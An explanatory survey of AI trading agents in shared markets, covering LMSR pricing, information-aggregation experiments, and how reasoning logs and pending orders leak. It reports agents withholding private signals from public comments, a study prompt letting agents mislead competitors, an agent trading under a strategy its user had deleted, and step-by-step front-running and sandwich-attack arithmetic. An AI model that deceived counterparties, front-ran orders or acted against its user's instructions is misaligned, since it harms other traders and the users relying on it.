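# AI agents trading in shared markets: copying, information leakage, collusion, and market designs that hide identities and reasoning

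## What is a shared market of AI agents, and what can each agent see?

A shared market of AI agents is a trading venue or betting pool where several agents trade on the same outcomes, so each agent's orders change the prices or payouts the others face. An AI agent here is a program that takes in information, chooses an action and carries it out through an interface without a person approving every step. Some of the agents that researchers study are small learning algorithms that find out by trial and error which orders make money. Many of the newer ones combine a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) with software that supplies market data and submits the model's orders.

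Economists have long been interested in markets as a way to pool scattered knowledge. Each trader may hold a private signal, which is information about the outcome that the others lack. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) describes how these signals affect the price. A trader who thinks the price is too high sells, and the others see the price fall and revise their own estimates based on what the seller probably knows. Pooling therefore requires traders to learn from one another's trades. But an agent that can learn from a trade can also copy it, or buy first if it learns of the order early enough. Agents that watch one another for a long time may also settle into prices that enrich them at others' expense. How much of this an agent can do depends on the market's rules.

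### Three market forms

Market rules matter a good deal even when traders are not clever. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes a 1993 experiment by Gode and Sunder in which computer traders bid at random, restricted only by a ban on loss-making trades. They were nearly as good as human traders at getting goods to whoever valued them most. The evidence on AI agents comes from markets with three sets of rules.

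In an order book, traders deal with one another. A trader posts a limit order, an offer to buy or sell a stated quantity at a stated price or better, and the order stays in the book until someone accepts it or the trader withdraws it. The highest offer to buy is the bid, the lowest offer to sell is the ask, and the gap between them is the spread. Electronic exchanges mostly process orders the instant they arrive, under what Aldridge calls price-time priority. Orders with the best price trade first, and those at the same price trade earliest first, so a lead of a few microseconds can be worth money.

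Stock exchanges use order books, and so do Polymarket and Kalshi, the two prediction markets that come up most often in this literature. A prediction market sells shares that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens, so people can read the price as a probability. On Polymarket, one Yes token and one No token can always be redeemed together for one USDC, a digital currency that tracks the dollar (Dubach, 2026, *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*). The two prices should therefore add up to one, and a Yes price of 0.62 means a probability of about 62%.

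In a parimutuel pool, the usual form of racetrack betting, everyone stakes money on an outcome, and the operator divides the whole pool, less any fee, among the winners in proportion to their stakes. There is no share price. Suppose 600 is staked on Yes and 400 on No, with no fee. If Yes wins, each unit staked on Yes returns 1,000/600, or about 1.67. If another agent adds 200 to Yes before the pool closes, the return drops to 1,200/800, or 1.50. Followers therefore reduce the payout of the agent they copy, and nobody knows the final payout until betting ends.

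The third form replaces the human counterparty with a formula. An automated market maker quotes a price for any trade at any time, and the formula that most experiments with AI agents use is the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), which the economist Robin Hanson devised. Let q_i be the number of shares of outcome i that traders hold. The market maker keeps a running total, the cost function:

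C(q) = b log(Σ exp(q_i/b))

The logarithm is the natural one, and the constant b sets how far a purchase of a given size moves the price. A trader whose purchase changes the holdings from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q). The price of one more very small piece of outcome i is the slope of this function:

p_i = exp(q_i/b) / Σ exp(q_j/b)

### One trade under the LMSR

In this example, b = 100. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) uses this value in its experiments, as does Galanis, who writes it as its inverse, 0.01. Nobody has traded yet, so the price of Yes is 0.50. An agent then arrives that estimates the probability of Yes at 0.70.

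A Yes share is worth 0.70 on average by that estimate, so the agent should buy until the price reaches 0.70. Solving the price formula for that point gives 100 × log(0.70/0.30), or about 84.7 shares. The cost function rises from 69.3 to 120.4, so the agent pays about 51.1, an average of 0.60 a share. If the event happens, the shares pay 84.7 and the agent gains 33.6; otherwise it loses the 51.1. The expected profit, using the agent's own 70% estimate, is about 8.2.

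If the agent had pushed the price past its estimate of 0.70 to 0.80, it would have paid 91.6 for 138.6 shares, and its expected profit would have fallen to 5.4. A risk-neutral agent that cares only about the present trade does best by moving the price exactly to its own estimate, which makes the rule attractive to researchers. This isn't always the best strategy for an agent that will trade again later, since it might gain by misleading the others first. The order of trades also matters, because once the first agent has moved the price to 0.70, a second agent with the same estimate can't expect to profit. Whoever funds the market maker pays the traders' profits, but the loss in a two-outcome market that opens at 0.50 can never exceed b log 2, which is 69.3 here.

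Laboratory results from the LMSR do not apply directly to Polymarket or Kalshi, which use order books. Galanis chose the LMSR because it fills every order immediately, so a missing counterparty could not explain a failure to pool information. On an order book, the agent in the example could buy only what others offered below 0.70, and it might wait a long time for the rest.

### One round of trading

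In Galanis's experiment, three language-model agents, each with £1,000, take turns in a fixed order for three, six or nine rounds. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the software writes a complete prompt for every turn. The prompt contains the question, the rules, the round number, the other traders' names, and the agent's private signal and objective. It also includes the history of trades and comments, the agent's holdings and earlier private reasoning, and a list of how far purchases and sales of various sizes would move the price. The model's reply has five fields: buy, sell or hold; which share; how many; a public justification; and private reasoning that only the same agent will see, on its next turn.

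One round from the published transcripts gives an idea of how well the agents traded. The question was whether a company's profits would pass a threshold, and the answer was Yes if at least two of three independent facts held, each with an even chance. The first agent knew that one of them held and correctly put the probability of Yes at 0.75. From a price of 0.50, its best single trade was to buy about 110 shares for 69. Instead it bought 534 shares for 465, which had an expected loss of about 65 at its own estimate. This drove the price to 0.995, which the agent wrongly described in its private note as still below its estimate. In its public comment, it cited only "my analysis" and did not mention the fact it knew. The other two agents then bought 500 shares each at a price of almost exactly 1.00. When its turn came again, the first agent held its position and suggested in its note that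 the others either had good news of their own or had taken its large order for a signal. All three facts did hold, so the final price was right, though largely because of the first agent's arithmetic error.

Other experiments leave fewer decisions to the model. In Begin and colleagues' markets, each of ten agents sees the current price and states an answer with a confidence. A fixed rule, which they call a heuristic, then determines how much the agent spends. If the confidence exceeds the price, the agent spends a fraction of its wealth equal to the difference, capped at 0.95. For example, an agent with $100 and a confidence of 0.70 at a price of 0.50 spends $20, which buys about 37 shares and moves the price to 0.59, still well below the agent's confidence. The market's behaviour therefore depends on this rule as well as on the model.

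*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave language models accounts to trade live on Kalshi and Polymarket, and ran a trading cycle every 15 to 45 minutes. In each cycle, the model receives current prices and spreads, its cash and open positions, its recent gains and losses, and a summary of its winning and losing patterns. It can also search the web and write notes to itself before ordering a trade. It can give reasons for the trade but doesn't have to. The software then checks that the account has enough money and that no single market takes up more than 15% of the account, and sends the order to the exchange.

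### What the others can see

Each step of such a round produces information that other agents could use, and markets differ in how much of it they disclose. The table compares Galanis's laboratory market with Polymarket.

| Information | Laboratory LMSR market | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Every trader sees it | Anyone can see it |
| Order before execution | None waits; each trade executes at once | Anyone can see the quantity on offer at each price, but not who posted it |
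| Executed trade | Every trader sees its size and the price change | Anyone can look up its size, price, buyer and seller |
| Identity | A fixed label, such as "trader 1" | A wallet address, without a name |
| Position | Others can add it up from the trades | Others can add it up from the wallet's trades |
| Comment | Every trader sees it, in markets that allow comments | Anyone can see it, if the trader posts one |
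| Reasoning log | The agent itself, later, and the experimenter | The agent's operator and, as a rule, the company that runs the model |

Polymarket is nearly anonymous before a trade and very open after it. Its live feed shows only prices and quantities. Dubach tried to infer from the feed's order-book updates whether a buyer or a seller had started each trade, and was right about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. But every trade also settles on a public blockchain, which adds a block roughly every two seconds and shows both wallets and which one bought. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026), one of several studies that use these records, covers 588 million trades by 2.48 million wallets. It cautions against treating each wallet as one trader, since one person may use several wallets and several people may share one.

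Polymarket publishes rankings of wallets by profit and by volume, so a would-be copier does not have to search the records for good traders. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) uses these rankings as data. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) identifies 1,681 candidate "smart money" wallets and follows their trades for a week. Additions to an existing position made up 55.3% of the observations and new positions 11.5%. If these wallets build their positions gradually, an observer who sees the first purchase has some reason to expect more.

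The reasoning log is the most revealing item on the list, because anyone who reads it can learn an agent's estimate and plan before the agent places an order. Written reasoning that others could still act on is pending reasoning. Disclosing it, like disclosing a private signal or an intended trade, is information leakage. The log can leak even if no exchange publishes it, because it passes through the operator's software and often through the servers of a model provider that serves many competing agents.

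### Where such agents trade now

Language-model agents trade real money in 2026, mostly in markets they share with people. Zhang and colleagues gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi. Over 57 days, from January to March, all six lost between 16.0% and 30.8%. On Polymarket, where the same models started four weeks later, the average loss was 1.1%. The accounts were too small to move prices much, so the results are evidence of the models' trading skill but hardly of their effects on one another.

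Robinhood (2026), an American retail broker, announced on 27 May that customers could connect their own AI agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets agents use outside services. The agent trades from a separate account. It can trade only shares at first, with event contracts planned for later. The agent can read the account's value, positions and order history, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*. Robinhood warns in its terms that data a customer shares with an AI provider leaves the broker's security environment.

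By late September Robinhood was offering ready-made agents, built on OpenAI and Anthropic models, to all of its roughly 29 million customers. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reports that more than 150,000 customers had already opened accounts for their own agents, and that eToro, Public and Coinbase also let users connect agents. He reports that agents at Robinhood make nearly 30 million transactions a day. That would be about 200 for each of the 150,000 accounts, so the figure may well include requests for data as well as trades.

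Much of the remaining evidence comes from public contests. In Alpha Arena, language models compete by trading on the cryptocurrency exchange Hyperliquid. It held $42,400 at the end of November 2025, according to *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026). *LiveTradeBench* (2025) tests models on American shares and ten live Polymarket questions. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replays recorded Kalshi order books, which makes results repeatable but means that no other trader reacts to what the agent does. Bot-only forecasting contests include the Metaculus tournaments and Foresight Arena.

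Nobody has a reliable count of the agents. CNA's press commentary *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That's terrifying* says that bots are "reportedly" behind 14 of Polymarket's 20 most profitable accounts, but gives no source. It also says that AI agents operate more than 30% of the platform's wallets, and credits that figure to the analytics platform LayerHub, working from CoinDesk data. Both figures are second-hand, and a wallet address does not show whether a language model, a conventional trading script or a person controls it. The label "agent" is also used loosely. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* surveys ten decentralised finance projects and finds that the great majority of their "agents" do not trade autonomously.

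### Five explanations for similar trades

When several agents in one market take the same side, observers can seldom tell why from the trades alone. Copying means adopting another agent's forecast or position. Front-running means trading ahead of an order that the agent knows is coming, to profit from the price change the order will cause. Herding means that an agent follows the visible choices of others instead of its own private signal, so the price never reflects that signal. Agents have correlated errors when they tend to be wrong on the same questions, whether or not they can see one another, as may happen when they run on the same model. Collusion is coordination that raises the agents' profits above the competitive level. It is explicit if they coordinate by communicating and tacit if they do so without any agreement or message.

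## How much do agents learn from one another's trades and messages?

A market needs some information leakage to produce accurate prices. If traders couldn't infer anything from one another's orders, each would move the price towards its own estimate, and the last to trade would undo what the others had contributed.

The company-profits market described earlier, the easiest in Galanis's experiment, illustrates how agents can learn from a trade. If the agents reason perfectly, agent 1, which knows that one of the three facts holds, buys until the price reaches 0.75. It would have moved the price to 0.25 if its fact had failed, so anyone who sees 0.75 can work out what agent 1 knows. Agent 2 knows that its own fact also holds. Two facts are enough for Yes, so it buys until the price is 1. Without inferring agent 1's fact from the price, agent 2 would also have estimated 0.75 and left the price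 alone.

### When trades can reveal everything

Ostrovsky (2012) worked out when this process succeeds even with strategic traders, who might hide what they know to profit later. In his model, each trader has part of the information, and the parts together determine a security's value. He proved that if the security is "separable", its price approaches that value as trading nears its end. This holds for any opening price and in every equilibrium, meaning every set of strategies from which no trader could gain by deviating alone.

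If a security isn't separable, trading can stop before the price reflects what the traders collectively know. Suppose two traders each see a different one of two fair coins, and the security pays 1 if the coins match. Whether a trader sees heads or tails, they still put the chance of a match at 0.50. At a price of 0.50, neither has a reason to trade, even though together they know whether the coins match.

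Now suppose the security pays 1 only if both coins land heads. A trader who sees tails knows the security is worthless and will sell at any price above zero. A trader who sees heads values it at 0.50 and will buy below that. If both coins are heads and the market opens at 0.25, the first purchase moves the price to 0.50. The other trader then infers that the buyer saw heads, and the price goes to 1.

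The formal definition generalises the coin example. A security is non-separable if, for some starting probabilities and some price, every trader expects the security to be worth exactly that price whatever signal the trader has received, even though the true value still varies among the possible cases. All other securities are separable. If the price of a separable security leaves out some of the pooled information, at least one trader expects a different value and can make money by trading, so the price can't settle there.

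Ostrovsky also gave a test for separability. For a security that pays 0 or 1, the test assigns each trader a number for each signal it might receive. The security is separable if some choice of numbers makes the traders' total positive whenever the security pays 1 and negative whenever it pays 0. For the security that pays only on two heads, +1 for heads and −2 for tails works, because the totals are 2 for two heads, −1 for one and −4 for none.

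No numbers work for the matching coins. Let h₁ and t₁ be one trader's numbers for heads and tails, and h₂ and t₂ the other's. The two matching cases require h₁ + h₂ > 0 and t₁ + t₂ > 0, so the four numbers must sum to more than zero. But the two mismatches require h₁ + t₂ < 0 and t₁ + h₂ < 0, so the same sum must be less than zero.

The theorem assumes ideal traders, and its guarantee is somewhat fragile. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024) note that a small change in traders' private information can make a separable security non-separable. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) showed, in theory and in an experiment, that separable securities can fail to pool information when some traders have imprecise beliefs and dislike bets with unknown odds. The opening price also matters in that case. Human markets fall well short of the ideal too. Galanis cites a study by Page and Siemroth of 664 experimental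 markets, where prices reflected almost all public information but less than half of what traders knew privately.

### Four tests of increasing difficulty

Galanis tested language models on four separable securities, so the theory predicts an accurate final price for each. The main wave, in January 2026, had 1,772 markets. Eight models, from the small gemma3:4b to Gemini 3 Flash, took part in twelve teams of three. Eight of the teams were three copies of the same model.

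In the Easy, Medium and Hard markets, each agent knows one fact. In the Very Hard markets, each agent knows two of three facts, and each is missing a different one. The table shows the prices that would result if every agent reasoned perfectly and traded to its own estimate, along with the median final price of the correct outcome. When the answer is No, the correct outcome's price is the price of a No share.

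| Structure | Yes pays if | Facts that hold | Ideal Yes price after agents 1, 2 and 3 trade | Median final price of the correct outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two facts hold | All three | 0.75, 1, 1 | Almost 1 |
| Medium | All three hold | Two; agent 3's fact fails | 0.25, 0.50, 0 | Almost 1 |
| Hard | All three hold | All three | 0.25, 0.50, 1 | 0.73 |
| Very Hard | Exactly two hold | All three | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.50 |

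The Very Hard market is difficult because agents have to learn from a price that doesn't move. The market's three facts are A, B and C. Agent 1 knows that B and C hold, so the answer depends on A, and it sets the price at 0.50. If B and C had both failed, agent 1 would have known the answer was No and set the price at zero, so everyone can rule that case out.

Agent 2 knows that A and C hold, but leaves the price at 0.50 because it doesn't know B. If C had failed, agent 2 would have inferred from agent 1's trade that B holds, known the answer, and moved the price to 1 or 0, depending on A. Agent 3 should therefore take the unchanged price as proof that C holds. It already knows that A and B hold, so it should conclude that the answer is No and sell until the price reaches zero.

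This is a version of a well-known puzzle, usually told about children with dirty faces or girls in red hats, who must work out their own state from the others' silence. When Galanis asked the models about the puzzle separately, they could describe it fairly accurately, but he found no sign in their comments or private notes that any of them had recognised it in the market.

Galanis concludes that the agents cannot handle problems that need more than two levels of reasoning about what others know, which is close to the limit for people. In an experiment by Kneeland that he cites, 44% of human subjects reasoned to a third level and 22% to a fourth. The experiments used different games, so the comparison is rough.

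The good results in the easier markets are also weaker evidence of learning than they look. In the Medium market, agent 3 always trades last and its own fact settles the answer, so it can set the right price without learning anything from the others. In the Easy market, agents that ignored one another would stop at a price of 0.75, but an agent that buys too much can push the price close to 1 by accident, as in the transcript described earlier.

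The Hard market is a better test, because three agents that learned nothing would each estimate 0.25. The median of 0.73 is far higher, so the agents probably learned something. But careless buying may explain part of the difference. Among the teams of weaker models, the average Yes price drifted to about 0.75 in both the Hard and the Very Hard markets, although the right answer was Yes in only one of them.

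### What stronger models changed

Galanis measures accuracy by log error, the negative natural logarithm of the correct outcome's final price. The median final price across all the January markets was 0.91, which gives an error of about 0.09. A price of 0.50 gives an error of 0.69, and a market that ends at the wrong extreme can have an error of up to 34.5. A few such markets raised the mean error to 5.18.

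Stronger models mainly prevented crashes. The teams ranged from 7 to 46 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of capability tests. Each additional point was associated with a mean log error 0.22 lower, but with almost no change in the median.

In April 2026 Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows the share of markets whose final price was within 0.1 of the security's true value.

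| Structure | January, all teams | January, four strongest teams | April, frontier teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 68.5% | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 69.3% | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | 44.0% | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very Hard | 18.7% | 22.2% | 16.7% |

The newer models mastered the Medium market, which requires the least learning, and improved only modestly on the Hard one. In the Very Hard market they were right no more often, but they made fewer confident mistakes. The share of markets that ended at the wrong extreme fell from 30.3% across all the January teams to 10.4%, while the share that ended near 0.50 rose from 37.6% to 66.0%. A price of 0.50 does less harm to someone who relies on it, but it contains none of the information the three agents had. Frontier models have improved since April, so these figures may not reflect what current ones can do.

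Running markets for six or nine rounds instead of three gave agents more opportunities to learn but did not make the markets significantly more accurate. Prompting agents to consider how their trades would affect others' later beliefs did not significantly improve accuracy either. The opening price had no detectable effect on average, although in the Very Hard structure the worst markets did worse when they opened closer to the truth.

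Trading later did seem to pay. After adjustment for other factors, agent 3 gained about £20 per market on average, while agent 1 lost £58 and agent 2 lost £100. The difference between agents 2 and 3 is only marginally significant under Galanis's most cautious assumptions. With perfect play, agent 3 would also have earned the most, because it sees the others' trades before making its own. It would have made £52, compared with £9 for agent 1 and £14 for agent 2. An agent also earned about £14 more for each point on its own index score, and £11 less for each point on the group's average.

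### What agents told one another

In about half the markets, agents could attach a public comment to each trade. Honest comments would have revealed the answer to every problem, because the three agents' facts together always determined it. Yet allowing comments did not significantly change accuracy. Markets with comments had a mean log error 0.19 below the overall average, well within the margin of error. The experiment could reliably detect a shift of about 0.8, so a large benefit is unlikely, but a small one is possible.

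The theory predicts this null result for perfectly rational traders, because their trades would reveal everything anyway. That can't be the explanation in the Hard and Very Hard markets, where trades clearly failed to reveal everything and honest comments would have helped. The agents seem to have left the useful facts out of their comments. An agent that will trade again has a reason to withhold a fact, because others could use it before the agent's next turn. Galanis therefore used three measures to compare each public comment with the private note that the same agent wrote for its own later use.

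The simplest measure is the word gap, the length of the private note minus that of the comment. Private notes averaged 83.5 words and comments 40. The notes were longer on average in 99% of markets, and in 94% of individual cases. Galanis calls this "information hoarding", and this is why he says agents hoarded information in 99% of markets. But length is a crude measure of secrecy. An agent has to save its calculations in the private note for its next turn, so the note could be longer even if the agent disclosed its fact in full in the comment.

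The cosine similarity between the two texts measures how closely their word proportions match, from 0 when they share no words to 1 when the proportions are identical. It has a similar weakness, since the score can be low even when an agent discloses its fact, if the disclosing sentence shares few words with a long private calculation.

For the third measure, Gemini 3 Flash read each comment and judged whether it revealed the agent's private signal truthfully, withheld it or stated the opposite. Galanis treated these as a scale from truth to lying, with withholding in between, and estimated what moved comments along it. He calls the scale "deception", but a higher score may mean only that agents withheld their signals more often. Gemini 3 Flash was also one of the eight models that wrote the comments.

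By this measure, agents were most guarded in round 1 and more open in rounds 3, 6 and 9. The estimates imply that, compared with round 1, the odds of a more deceptive rating were about 49% lower in round 3, 43% lower in round 6 and 39% lower in round 9, but only 8% lower in round 8. The markets lasted three, six or nine rounds, so this pattern looks like a plan to keep information secret while it is valuable and disclose it at the end, when sharing it can no longer hurt the agent.

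Galanis doubts that the agents planned it, because the pattern doesn't match their incentives. In a nine-round market, agent 3 trades in rounds 6 and 9, so it should still be guarded in round 6, but openness rose sharply in that round. Agents 1 and 2 have nothing left to protect after their last trades in rounds 7 and 8, yet they showed no significant increase in openness in those rounds. He suggests that the models treat multiples of three as possible endings. Agent 3 always trades in those rounds, so the pattern may also come from trading third. Neither explanation involves an agent working backwards from its own last trade. Telling agents to maximise profits over all rounds had almost no effect on their comments, and widened the word gap by less than one word.

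In the published transcript, agents 2 and 3 left their facts out of their opening comments, as agent 1 had done. Agent 2 wrote that the probability of Yes was "substantially higher" than the market price, although the price was already almost exactly 1. Its comment closely resembles the one agent 1 had just posted, so agent 2 may have imitated the wording. If it did, the missing fact is not evidence that agent 2 was acting strategically.

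Agents given information about earlier markets wrote differently but did not trade better. In a further 1,728 markets, Galanis gave the January models a summary of the first results. It included every trader's intelligence score and said that the third trading position was the most profitable and that public comments had no effect on accuracy. Accuracy and profits did not improve, but the word gap grew by about 15 words, and the odds of a more deceptive rating rose to about 2.4 times their earlier level. The agents may have become more secretive, or they may have put less into comments after reading that comments made no difference. The longer prompt also gave them more to discuss in private. Galanis ran these markets after the first wave instead of randomly assigning the summary within it, so he treats the differences as associations.

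### Learning to predict the other agents

Agents can also learn how others behave without learning anything about the asset itself. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, studied this in a simulated asset market where agents submit forecasts instead of orders. Six agents each forecast the next period's price, and a formula turns the average forecast into the current price:

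current price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

The 3 is the average dividend, and 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is the asset's fundamental value (what its future dividends are worth today). Higher forecasts raise the price, so they partly come true. For example, if all six agents forecast 100, the price is about 98.1. If one of them forecasts 60 instead, the price is about 91.7.

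Agents earn up to 1,300 points a period for an accurate forecast of the price, and nothing if they miss by more than 7. They see past prices and their own forecasts and earnings. They can't see other agents' forecasts or exchange messages, so they can learn about one another only through the price.

Saxena and colleagues also discuss "data leakage", where a model may have seen the test material in its training data and be repeating what it memorised. This is separate from leakage between agents. It is a risk here because the market copies a published 2008 experiment with human subjects. An agent that forecasts 60 might have calculated the value from the dividend and the interest rate or recalled it from its training data.

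The researchers first ran markets in which all six agents used the same model. Five of the 15 models produced price bubbles in at least some runs, with prices above 300 for three periods or more. With three others, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, prices stayed at or very near 60. The remaining seven formed no bubbles but made biased or unstable forecasts.

Mixing models made the outcome much harder to predict. In 50 runs of a market with six different models, bubbles formed about half the time, although only two of the six produced bubbles in markets made up only of their own copies. The two models that had kept to 60 among their own copies must have moved away from it in the mixed market, because prices rose higher than the formula allows with both at 60.

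To see how a stronger model adapts, the researchers placed one Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5 Mini agent in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B, a smaller model that reliably produces bubbles. Both stronger models first forecast 60, lost earnings as the price moved away, and began to follow the trend. GPT-5 Mini shifted gradually, first blending the fundamental value with the recent trend and later dropping the fundamental value. Gemini 3 Flash soon began to estimate what the other agents would forecast and based its own forecast on that. This account is based on the justifications the models wrote with their forecasts, which may not fully describe how the models made them.

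Gemini 3 Flash earned an average of 535.5 points a period over 15 runs, compared with 387.9 for the Qwen agents in the same markets. GPT-5 Mini earned 320.1, less than the 405.8 earned by the Qwen agents around it. Being a stronger model was therefore not enough to earn more, and understanding the other agents well seems to have made the difference. Gemini 3 Flash was also the only one of Galanis's eight January models to make a profit on average, although his market rewarded different skills.

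Of the two newcomers, GPT-5 Mini dampened the price swings with its cautious averages, while Gemini 3 Flash amplified them and made bubbles shorter and sharper. Gemini's profitable forecasts helped drive the price further from 60, because agents in this market earn money only for predicting the price, not for knowing what the asset is worth.

A prediction market limits this problem because a share eventually pays out according to the event's outcome, whatever traders believed about one another. But an agent on Polymarket can sell before the outcome is decided, and one that plans to do so still has a reason to forecast what other agents will pay.

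## How does an agent profit from seeing another agent's order or reasoning early?

An agent that sees a rival's buy order before it executes can buy first, wait for the rival's order to push the price up, and sell, without needing to forecast what others will pay. The earlier LMSR example shows how much this is worth. The market maker uses b = 100 and the price of Yes is 0.50. Agent A, which puts the probability of Yes at 0.70, has sent an order for 84.7 Yes shares. Agent B sees the pending order and trades first.

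### One front-run trade, step by step

| Step | Price of Yes | Cash |
|---|---|---|
| B buys 84.7 shares | Rises from 0.50 to 0.70 | B pays 51.1 |
| A's order for 84.7 shares executes | Rises from 0.70 to 0.845 | A pays 65.9 |
| B sells its 84.7 shares | Falls from 0.845 to 0.70 | B receives 65.9 |

B ends with no shares and a gain of 14.8, whether or not the event happens. A pays 65.9 for shares that are worth 59.3 on average by its own estimate, so B's trades turn A's expected profit of 8.2 into an expected loss of about 6.6. B's gain comes entirely from A. Under the LMSR, the total cost of a series of trades depends only on the holdings at the start and the end, so the market maker collects 51.1, the same as it would have without B. The price also ends at 0.70 with or without B, so someone who looks only at that price would not notice the attack.

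B can profit without an opinion about the event, but it needs to know the size of A's order and to trade immediately before and after it, because a third agent that sells in between could leave B with a loss. If A sets no price limit, the more B buys first, the more it gains. With enough money, B could push the price close to 1. A would then pay almost 84.7 for shares that can pay out at most 84.7, and B's gain would approach 33.6.

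Now suppose A refuses to buy at any price above 0.70. If B buys its 84.7 shares first, the price is already at A's limit and A buys nothing. B has taken the whole trade, including the expected profit of 8.2, but its gain is no longer riskless. It has to hold the shares and rely on A's judgement, and it loses 51.1 if the event doesn't happen.

If B knows the limit, it can still make a smaller gain without risk. It buys half the shares, 42.4, for 23.4, which moves the price to 0.604. A's order then buys another 42.4 shares for 27.7 before it reaches the limit. B sells its own shares for the same 27.7 and keeps 4.3, while A's expected profit falls from 8.2 to 2.0. If the market maker cancels the unfilled half of A's order, the price ends at 0.604 instead of 0.70, so this version of the attack also makes the market less accurate.

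### Following a trade that has already happened

*Back-Running* (Yang and Zhu, 2020) studies traders who start with no information about an asset and learn only from orders that the market has already filled, which it calls back-running. (On blockchains, the word usually means placing a trade directly behind someone else's, like B's final sale above.) Suppose A buys 40.5 shares for 22.3, which raises the price to 0.60, and plans to buy the remaining 44.2 on its next turn. B sees the completed purchase, guesses that A wants more, and buys 44.2 shares itself for 28.8. A keeps an expected profit of 6.1 on its first purchase but loses the 2.2 it expected from the second. B may have misread A's plans, and it now holds a risky position.

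Studies of stock markets have found evidence of this behaviour. Yang and Zhu cite van Kervel and Menkveld's study of Swedish shares, which found that some high-frequency traders first sell to a large institutional buyer, then switch sides and buy alongside it if its order takes a long time to complete. Korajczyk and Murphy found a similar pattern in Canada, where institutions' trading costs fell after a rule change made high-frequency trading more expensive.

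An agent that copies agent A's position doesn't have to predict the next order, because it buys what A already holds. It can't expect a profit once A has moved the price to 0.70, so copying is profitable only when A has left some of its information out of the price. Begin and colleagues' spending rule has this effect, since an agent with $100 and a confidence of 0.70 stops buying at a price of 0.59. A copier that buys the next 48 shares pays $31.1 and can expect to make about $2.6 if 0.70 is the right probability. Agent A loses nothing unless it wanted to buy more. In a parimutuel pool, it would lose immediately, since each copier's stake reduces its payout.

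### What reasoning text adds to an order

An order shows a direction and a size, and the reader has to guess the belief behind them. The guess can be badly wrong. The first agent in Galanis's transcript drove the price to 0.995, although its own estimate was 0.75. A rival that saw only the order would have concluded that the agent was almost certain. One that could read the private note would have known that Yes was far too expensive. It could have bought 424 No shares for about 28, and they would have been worth about 106 on average by the first agent's own estimate. (Yes was the right answer in this case, so the rival would have lost the 28.)

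An agent's reasoning may also include the evidence for its estimate, which helps a reader judge whether to trust the estimate or whether it rests on news the price already reflects. The reasoning may also reveal the agent's next trade and planned exit, which a back-runner would otherwise have to guess.

The trading logs in Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* show how detailed these plans can be. Nof1, a startup, runs Alpha Arena, where each model attaches a justification, a confidence score and an exit plan to its trades. On 19 October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 bought 0.62 bitcoin at about $108,000. It planned to take profits at $111,000, cut its losses at $106,361, and abandon the trade if a momentum indicator fell below 40. It kept to the plan through 443 consecutive evaluations over almost 16 hours, until the price reached the target and the position closed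 automatically.

Anyone who read the plan knew which prices would trigger a sale. This was worth little in the bitcoin market, where a sale of about $69,000 hardly moves the price. In a small prediction market, a reader could sell just before the planned sale and buy back more cheaply afterwards.

Agents don't always trade for the reasons they write down. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, studied two large groups of trading agents that their company ran. One agent opened 31 of 32 positions under a strategy that its user had deleted and was still citing the strategy three weeks later. Exit plans were more dependable when the software turned them into standing orders, and no agent abandoned its plan in the 131 such exits the researchers examined.

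An agent that knows others are reading its statements can also use them to deceive. In *Market-Dependent Communication in Multi-Agent Alpha Generation* (2025), the prompt for competing agents permits them to share real insights, withhold information or mislead their competitors. Each agent sees the others' earlier statements before making its own. A rival that trades on a misleading statement may be buying what the agent that wrote it wants to sell.

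### Who can see an order or its reasoning

| Who | What they could see | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Other agents | Completed trades and public comments | Documented; many markets show both by design |
| Brokers and trading venues | Customers' orders, before or during execution | Leaks documented among human institutional traders |
| Blockchain relays, validators and auction bidders | Transactions waiting for execution | Documented, with measured profits |
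| Contest operators and their audiences | Reasoning, positions and exit plans | Publication documented; trading on it only possible |
| Model providers and routing services | The prompt and the reply, before the order reaches the market | Access documented; trading on it only possible |

Di Maggio and colleagues, as summarised by Yang and Zhu, studied the transactions of a group of institutional investors and found signs that brokers sometimes tell their best clients about orders from well-informed customers. Those clients then earn unusually high returns by trading in the same direction.

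A model provider could learn of a trade even earlier, because its servers generate the text that contains the order. Barton and colleagues' second group of agents added another company to the chain by sending requests through OpenRouter, which passes them on to model providers. On one day in July 2026, 86 of the group's 91 active agents used the same model. A provider serving that model could read many competing traders' plans at once. Their earlier group ran an open model through SGLang, software that operators can install on their own servers, which removes the outside provider. These arrangements are not evidence that a provider has traded on its customers' reasoning.

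### Measured profits from front-running on blockchains

The best measurements come from blockchains, where public records let researchers reconstruct the order of trades. Traders call the three steps in the first table a sandwich attack, because the victim's purchase sits between the attacker's purchase and sale. Many blockchain exchanges are automated market makers, though they usually don't use the LMSR formula. On Ethereum, a transaction normally waits in a public queue called the mempool, where bots can read it before it executes. Many users now send theirs through private channels instead.

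*No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz et al., 2026) examined whether such protections work. It searched six blockchains for sandwich attacks on supposedly protected transactions between July 2023 and June 2026, and counted only bots with at least 100 attacks.

| Blockchain | Attacks | Bots | Profit after fees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solana | 28.0 million | 8,631 | $345.2 million | Validators at first, later trading applications |
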